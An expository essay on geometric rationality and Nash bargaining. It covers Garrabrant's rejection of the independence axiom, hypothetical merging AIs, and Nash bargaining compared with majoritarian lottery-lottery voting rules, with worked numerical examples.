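Thompson sampling has the advantage of continued exploration. Suppose a false hypothesis agrees with the true one about everything except a certain path, where it predicts that wolves will eat the traveller. An agent that maximises expected reward may never take the path and so never find out that there are no wolves. An agent that uses Thompson sampling takes the path occasionally, and each safe trip lowers the probability it assigns to the wolf hypothesis. In Garrabrant's model, if the true hypothesis starts with a positive probability, the chance of taking the right action approaches 1.

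A commenter gave an example where this goes badly. A suitcase has a six-digit lock, and a correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. If each combination is a separate hypothesis, Thompson sampling never passes, because under every hypothesis some guess beats passing. The obvious fix is to treat the unknown combination as chance within one hypothesis and take the ordinary average over it. Garrabrant calls the line between the two kinds of averaging the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Inside the boundary, one part may lose out for the sake of the total, while outside it each part keeps its share. Garrabrant has no general rule for where to draw it.

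### A preference that breaks independence

In a post of 27 November 2022, Garrabrant turned this into a definition of rational preference, meant only for that post. A preference between lotteries is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values from 0 to 1, such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high a value of

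G_{U∼P} E_{O∼L} U(O).

Here L is the lottery, O an outcome and U a utility function. The formula takes the ordinary expectation of each utility function over the outcomes, then combines the results with a geometric expectation. If P puts all its weight on one utility function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Both layers are essential because a single geometric expectation over outcomes only maximises the expected logarithm of utility, which is ordinary expected utility with a different utility function. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) covers a family of averages for which the same is true. Kelly betting, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, therefore violates none of the axioms of expected utility.

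An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes, because an average cannot exceed all the values being averaged. Alice and Bob, taken together as one agent, prefer the lottery between Atlanta and Boston to either city, so by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern they must violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which requires that the preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion.

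Garrabrant's example adds a possible job for Bob in California, where he could try to save the world. The couple think there is an 80% chance he will get an offer and must decide in advance where to go if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the example works if California is worth 0.2 to Alice, the same as Boston, and 1 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
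| Boston | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.213 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.172 |

Boston beats Atlanta when California is not an option, but Atlanta is the better fallback when there is an 80% chance of California. Bob already does so well in expectation that the couple should choose for the remaining 20% based on Alice's interests. Atlanta is still the better fallback if they can toss a coin between the two cities, since Atlanta for certain has a higher product than any mixture of them.

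### Can someone take their money?

The standard argument against such preferences is a Dutch book, a series of trades that is certain to leave a person worse off. Suppose the couple choose Atlanta as their fallback, and the offer does not come. A trader now lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare only the two cities, they pay the penny for a plan they could have had for nothing.

Garrabrant replies that they would refuse to switch. They are updateless, meaning they carry out the plan they would have chosen before learning how things turned out. In planning, they balanced Bob's loss in this case against his gain in the case where the offer came, and they still count that gain when the offer doesn't come. Garrabrant adds that even if they never made a plan and the job disappears overnight, they should do what they would have agreed to beforehand.

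This stops the Dutch book, but it raises other problems. One commenter objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston and has merely made a promise that would have bad consequences if he broke it. Garrabrant answered that the preference belongs to the couple, not to Bob. That answer is fair if the couple act as one agent, but it doesn't explain why Bob should honour an agreement he never made. It is also unclear which earlier date counts as "beforehand". With the utilities above, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California exceeds 1 in 27. If the chance was 80% last week but 1% the year before, the better fallback depends on which date the couple plan from.

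Another commenter proposed keeping independence by letting utilities depend on facts, so that "Atlanta after missing out on the job" could have a different value from plain "Atlanta". But in both cases where the couple end up choosing between the two cities, they have no offer. The cases differ in how likely the offer used to be. If outcomes can include their own past probabilities, independence no longer rules out much, because we can describe almost any reversal as a choice between different outcomes. The proposal works better if the couple settle on one joint utility function at the start and never revise it, but then they have to give up one of the two choices in the example.

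Alice and Bob might also both do better with a payment than with a fairer choice of city. Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, and insure her in advance against having to move there. Garrabrant agrees that if they can transfer utility freely at a known rate, they should maximise the total and settle up afterwards. He says the example involves a house and the rest of their lives because there might be no payment large enough.

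*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much payments between bargainers can matter. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. Without payments, Nash bargaining gives them 50 tokens each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and wastes half a billion dollars. With payments, Bob takes every token and gives Alice $500 million. A reader found it odd that Alice's poor exchange rate doesn't reduce her share. According to the post, no money exists until both agree, so their positions are symmetric. Both divisions are Nash bargaining solutions, but over different sets of options, so the example is a reason to include every available option, not to reject the rule.

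### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that if a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Some critics conclude that a group following any other rule has a decision procedure but no preferences.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* uses the theorem to make a sharper criticism. A person's utility function already includes their attitude to risk. If neither Alice nor Bob wants more certainty than their utilities imply, the couple have no reason to be more cautious on their behalf. The post also argues that sums look unfair only in artificial examples. If each extra kilogram of food is worth less than the last, maximizing a weighted sum means sharing the food.

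The second point doesn't help when the good is indivisible. The couple can live in only one city, and changing the odds in a lottery between two cities trades Alice's expected utility for Bob's at a constant rate, even if both get diminishing returns from other goods. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities therefore either selects one city or ranks all the lotteries equally, so it never singles out a compromise.

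The post is also wrong that only weighted sums satisfy Harsanyi's condition about indifference. If Alice and Bob are each indifferent between two lotteries, their expected utilities are the same under both, and so is the product. The product fails only the assumption that the group obeys independence, which is the assumption in dispute. So the theorem shows that the couple must give up independence, but not that doing so is a mistake. Equal weights give totals of 1.2 for California, 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.5 for Boston, so the couple would choose Atlanta both as the fallback and if California had never come up. They would choose Boston in the second case only if Bob's weight were more than one and a half times Alice's. A weighted sum can therefore account for each of the couple's two choices, but only with different weights.

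### Agents made of parts

Fourteen years before Garrabrant's post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described two AIs with the same problem. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other if at least 60% becomes staples. They want to merge to avoid a war. But a merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

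Nash bargaining picks the deal that maximises the product of the two AIs' gains. If the merged AI pursues paperclips with probability p, and the two goals would succeed with probabilities s and t, the product is p(1 − p)st, which is highest at p = 1/2 whatever s and t are. This assumes that both get nothing without a deal; an AI that expected to win a war would demand a higher probability for its own goal. A commenter suggested that the AIs toss a trusted coin and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser for the winner's goal. That would work, but no expected-utility maximiser could have the two AIs' joint preference for tossing the coin.

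Dai also gave a case where the conflict is over beliefs. Two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination uses up a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it. It would leave the safe shut, so both AIs would rather stay separate.

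StrivingForLegibility's 2024 posts showed that any outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing maximizes the weighted geometric average of such a group's utilities for some set of weights. If everyone's utility there is positive, the weights can make it the only best outcome, even where the parties trade off at a constant rate. For example, if two people who value money linearly split $100 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, they get $30 and $70. Maximizing a weighted sum either gives everything to one of them or makes all splits equally good, and a tiny change in the weights can move the whole $100 from one to the other. But since almost any efficient deal fits some set of weights, calling a group geometrically rational predicts little unless we know the weights beforehand.

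*Coalitional agency* (2024), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, applies the idea inside a single agent. Ngo treats an agent's goals as parts that bargain with each other and try to preserve themselves, and credits Garrabrant with persuasive arguments that the result of bargaining need not obey the usual axioms. An early goal might then keep its influence as the agent becomes more intelligent, instead of losing out to one simple goal. The weak point is enforcing old bargains, which later versions of the agent may find burdensome. Ngo has only a tentative argument that they would keep them, which is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can expect its future self to do the same.

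Ngo returned to this problem in 2025. Whoever loses a coin toss has a reason to back out, and parties who cannot see each other's utilities have a reason to lie about their own. Ngo therefore proposed that the parts should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, and choose procedures that reward honesty, such as having one party cut the cake and the other choose. For a whole agent, Ngo suggested a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for actions and voting for values. Ngo called the work vague and tentative.

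A commenter objected that two AIs should want an efficient merger, and that every efficient merger amounts to maximising some weighted sum, with a coin toss if necessary. Ngo replied that such a merger requires either one party to trust the other with complete control or a way to build the merged agent that neither party can abuse. The disagreement is partly about how well AIs could inspect each other, and a theorem about ideal bargains cannot settle that question.

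*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (2024) applies Garrabrant's idea to an economy, which may be a more familiar example. Someone who cares a lot about a possible event spends money preparing for it, and so has less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes the economy's collective preferences for the case where it doesn't happen, just as a chance of California changed the couple's fallback.

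A reconstruction of the whole theory, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, starts with two expected-utility maximisers and builds larger agents from them. Its main difficulty is setting the zero point for each party's utility. With two parties, zero can be what each would get by acting alone, but with three or more, some may form a faction and leave the others out. The theory also has to exclude any option that leaves a party below zero, because the product of two negative utilities is positive.

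In the reconstruction, bargaining in stages can also give a different result from bargaining all at once. Suppose two groups score each option by the product of their own members' gains. Option A scores 0.5 for both groups, and option B scores 0.3 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. If all the members bargain together, A wins by 0.25 to 0.24. But suppose the groups bargain as units, and without a deal the first group would score zero and the second 0.3. Measured from those scores, the product of the groups' gains is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B, so B wins. How to set the zero points so that agents can combine into larger agents without this happening remains an open question, as does whether the smallest parts must be ordinary expected-utility maximisers.

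## Does Nash bargaining solve the voting problem?

Nash bargaining gives a voting system that always has an answer, but only by dropping the majority comparison that Garrabrant asked about. Lorxus, a mathematician who writes on LessWrong under that name, proposed the change in posts on 3 and 10 May 2024, when the original conjecture was still open.

Under the new rule, a lottery-lottery's score is the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities, weighted by their shares of the electorate. Each voter's expected utility is averaged over both draws. One lottery-lottery dominates another if its score is at least as high, so a maximal one has the highest possible score. The result of a maximal lottery-lottery is the Nash bargaining solution with every voter's zero point at utility 0.

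The motive in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, the earlier of the two posts, is to protect minorities. An outcome scores zero if it leaves any voter with an expected utility of zero, however well everyone else does. The post also adds a third possibility to Garrabrant's comparison of voting with war, in which the sides get the deal that their soldiers would strike if they had time to negotiate before fighting.

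With finitely many voters, a small change in the probabilities changes each voter's expected utility only slightly, and so changes the score only slightly. The score is therefore a continuous function on a compact set, so it has a maximum. The jump at indifference that blocked the earlier proofs doesn't occur, because the rule doesn't count how many voters prefer one option to another. The 25-voter counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture has a solution under this rule, which elects x, y and z with probabilities of about 0.515, 0.155 and 0.330.

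Garrabrant replied that this redefines maximal lottery-lotteries as the Nash bargaining solution, whose existence was never in doubt. Garrabrant likes Nash bargaining and dislikes majoritarianism, but had meant lottery-lotteries as the strongest version of majoritarianism. Under Nash bargaining, being the favourite of most voters is not enough to win. Lorxus conceded that the post "sure doesn't prove that they exist", and added a note to the second post that it is not quite about the same thing as Garrabrant's series.

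### One draw is enough

The second layer of lottery makes no difference under the new rule. Garrabrant's voters average over only the inner draw, but under this rule they average over both, so only each candidate's final chance of winning affects the score. Cycles cannot return, because the rule ranks lotteries by a single number. The construction is no stronger than a single-layer "geometric maximal lottery", as James Payor, who works on AI alignment, suspected in a comment.

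This explains most of the non-uniqueness that Lorxus reports, since many lottery-lotteries lead to the same final probabilities. In a few cases, the final probabilities themselves can differ. Suppose one voter gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 1/2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1/2. Electing C for certain gives each voter 1/2, and so does an even draw between A and B. Any mixture of these two lotteries does the same, so C's chance of winning can be anything from 0 to 1. But the voters have no reason to care which solution they get, because each voter's expected utility is the same in all of them. If two solutions gave some voter different expected utilities, a mixture of the two would score higher than either, because the logarithm is strictly concave.

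### Which criteria it meets

Lorxus proposed a criterion called modularity to replace consistency and participation. When two electorates merge, modularity scores a result by the weighted geometric mean of its scores in each. The merged electorate's result must score at least as high as letting either electorate decide alone, or tossing a weighted coin to choose which one decides. Nash bargaining passes automatically, because it maximises that same mean over a set of options that includes all three alternatives, so passing is weak evidence in its favour.

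The replacement was also unnecessary. Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum over voters, so a lottery that is best for each of two electorates is also best for the merged one. Apart from ties, Nash bargaining is therefore consistent. It also satisfies the strong form of participation that maximal lotteries fail, which requires that voting never lower a voter's expected utility. Before a new voter joins, the chosen lottery already has the highest possible score among the other voters, so no change can raise their score. The new lottery must score at least as well as the old one among all voters, so the new voter's expected utility cannot have fallen.

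Nash bargaining also satisfies lottery independence, again apart from ties, because adding a lottery as a candidate doesn't make any new final probabilities possible. It fails only one of the three criteria that Garrabrant hoped would single out lottery-lotteries, the lottery Condorcet criterion. Lorxus sketches a proof that Nash bargaining meets a stronger majoritarian condition, but an election with two candidates shows that the sketch is wrong.

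### The rules compared

Suppose 51% of voters want only A and 49% want only B. A beats every other lottery by 51 to 49, so the majoritarian rule elects A for certain. Nash bargaining gives A a 51% chance and B a 49% chance, just as it matched probabilities when the bargaining parties were hypotheses.

*(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* has a less symmetrical example with three blocs:

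| Share of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 48% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |

The results, with random dictatorship for comparison, are:

| Election | Majority comparison | Nash bargaining | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% want only A, 49% only B | A for certain | A 0.51, B 0.49 | A 0.51, B 0.49 |
| Anarchy worth less than 1/3 | 1/3 for each leader | 1/3 for each leader | 1/3 for each leader |
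| Three blocs | A for certain | A 0.51, C 0.49 | A 0.51, C 0.49 |
| Three blocs, with B worth 0.5 to the 48% | A for certain | B for certain | A 0.51, C 0.49 |

Lorxus thought electing A in the three-bloc election was absurd, because 49% of voters would get nothing. B has a higher geometric score than A (0.080 versus 0), but it is a poor compromise, worth almost nothing to the 48%. The lottery between A and C scores 0.385, the highest of any lottery.

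The post also argues that ordinary averaging of utilities would not solve the problem, because A averages 0.306 and B only 0.291. That comparison leaves out C, which averages 0.49. Ordinary averaging would elect C with certainty and give the 51% nothing, but only because the 51% don't use the top of the scale.

Nash bargaining differs from random dictatorship only when there is a good enough compromise. If B is worth 0.5 to the 48%, it wins for certain, and every bloc does better than under random dictatorship. The 51% get 0.55 instead of 0.306, the 48% get 0.5 instead of 0.49, and the 1% get 0.55 instead of 0.49. B has some chance of winning once its value to the 48% exceeds about 0.07, and it wins for certain from about 0.49 upwards. The majoritarian rule elects A whatever B is worth to the 48%, because the 51% slightly prefer A.

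The majoritarian rule has a problem if we change the anarchy election slightly, so that anarchy is worth 0.4 to each of the three voters. All three now prefer anarchy to an even draw among the leaders, and Nash bargaining elects it for certain. The majoritarian rule cannot elect anarchy for certain, because a coin toss between two of the leaders is worth 0.5 to each of those two and beats anarchy 2 to 1.

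If we use a grid of lotteries that includes these coin tosses, the majoritarian rule has a solution. Averaging that solution over every way of swapping the three voters' roles gives a solution that treats them alike. This averaged solution elects a leader at least some of the time, with each leader equally likely, so each voter's expected utility is below 0.4 and all three would rather have anarchy. Garrabrant objected to maximal lotteries because they can fail to choose an option that everybody prefers, and adding a second draw doesn't always prevent this.

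### What a group can guarantee itself

A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal objected that 51% of voters can make their candidate win, however the rest vote, by rating that candidate 1 and all others 0. The commenter suggested keeping the majority comparison but excluding every lottery that any voter rates below random dictatorship. A group with x% of the vote can then guarantee its favourite at least an x% chance of winning by rating every other candidate 0.

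In the elections above without a good compromise, this leaves only the lottery that random dictatorship would produce. If B is worth 0.5 to the 48%, more lotteries qualify. The 51% then get their favorite of these, which is a 98% chance of B and a 2% chance of A. That lottery is worth 0.49 to the 48%, the same as random dictatorship. The minority is guaranteed at least what random dictatorship would give it, but the majority still chooses among the lotteries that meet this guarantee. The jump at indifference also remains, so the remedy alone does not guarantee that a solution exists.

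Nash bargaining gives the same guarantee without a special restriction. Suppose a group with share s wants only A, who has probability p of winning. Scaling down every candidate's chance by a small fraction and giving the freed probability to A lowers every other voter's expected utility by at most that fraction, and raises the group's by that fraction times (1 − p)/p. At the maximum, no such move can improve the score, so s(1 − p)/p is at most 1 − s, which means p is at least s. The guarantee also covers a lone voter who wants a terrible candidate, the case behind Garrabrant's practical objection to random dictatorship.

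### Zero points and honest ballots

Adding a constant to a voter's utilities never affects the result under the majoritarian rule, but it can decide the election under Nash bargaining. If the 49% in the two-candidate election give A a utility of 0.5 instead of 0, and still give B 1, A's chance of winning rises from 51% to 100%.

Setting each voter's zero at their worst candidate doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a third candidate with no chance of winning joins. The 51% like this candidate no better than B, and the 49% like them much less than A. If the 49% then rate A halfway between their worst and best candidates, A again wins for certain, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

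Payor thought of the bargaining rule as giving each voter the power to stop the process and send everyone to the zero point. A candidate whom any voter rates at 0 cannot win for certain if some lottery gives every voter more than 0. Payor asked whether voters could exploit this. Lorxus argued that they could not, because the rule requires each voter to give every candidate a different number, so a voter can rate only one candidate at 0.

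But voters can still gain by understating the value of a compromise. Suppose two voters each have a favourite that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other voter, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If both are honest, the compromise is certain to win. If one voter claims the compromise is worth 0.4 and the other is honest, the liar's favourite wins with probability 1/6 and the compromise wins otherwise. Based on their true values, this outcome is worth 0.75 to the liar and 0.58 to the honest voter. If both claim 0.4, the result is an even draw between their favourites, which is worth only 0.5 to each.

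Majority comparison has the same problem. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* describes it as strategyproof, but Garrabrant has since said that the lottery-lottery system is not strategyproof. The system's equilibrium sometimes takes value from a voter until that voter is indifferent, and a voter who lies about their preferences may be able to keep more.

### The Nash Lottery and MaxParC

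Four years before Lorxus's posts, Heitzig and Simmons studied the same bargaining rule in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), where they call it the Nash Lottery. They prove that the logarithm is the only function of a voter's expected rating that gives groups power in proportion to their size. They also find that an option good enough for everybody still wins when voters are strategic.

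The two-voter example fits this. If both voters claim that the compromise is worth just over 0.5, it still wins for certain, and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by claiming a lower value. So strategic voting doesn't have to destroy the compromise, as long as the voters don't both understate its value too much.

Heitzig and Simmons list three drawbacks of the Nash Lottery. Counting the votes requires numerical optimisation, which few voters could check. Raising the rating of one option can increase another option's chance of winning. The Nash Lottery also often uses more randomness than it needs. Their alternative, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), treats each rating as a conditional promise to approve an option. A voter who rates an option 40 out of 100 approves of it only if fewer than 40% of voters do not approve of it. Once approvals are settled, MaxParC draws one ballot at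 random and, among the options that ballot approves, elects the one with the most approvals overall.

Suppose 51 voters favour A, 49 favour C, and the 51 give a compromise B a rating of 40. If the other 49 give B any rating above 0, everyone's condition is met and B is certain to win. If the 49 give B a rating of 0, the method falls back to electing A or C, depending on whose ballot is drawn. The 51 therefore risk nothing by offering to compromise.

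Heitzig and Simmons compared both methods with eight others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategically coordinated. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least-liked option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 61% under both their methods. It was 57% under random dictatorship and about 67% under four common majoritarian methods, including plurality and approval voting. Most of the simulated voters typically preferred the majoritarian results, as one would expect from methods that give majorities their way.

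The loss in average utility was small compared with the inequality under majority rule. In more than three quarters of the cases, the utility gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under score voting was at least seven times the average voter's loss from switching to MaxParC. Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones, though the assumed distribution of preferences affected most results more than voting behaviour did. Simulations with random preferences are weak evidence about how a determined faction would vote in a real election.

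The two methods also appear in the journal article *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2025). In the 2020 version, Heitzig and Simmons mainly recommend them for everyday group decisions, where the stakes are low and good and bad luck even out over many draws. For larger decisions, they suggest dividing something like a budget or the seats in a parliament instead of the chance of winning, so that a minority gets its share without a lottery.
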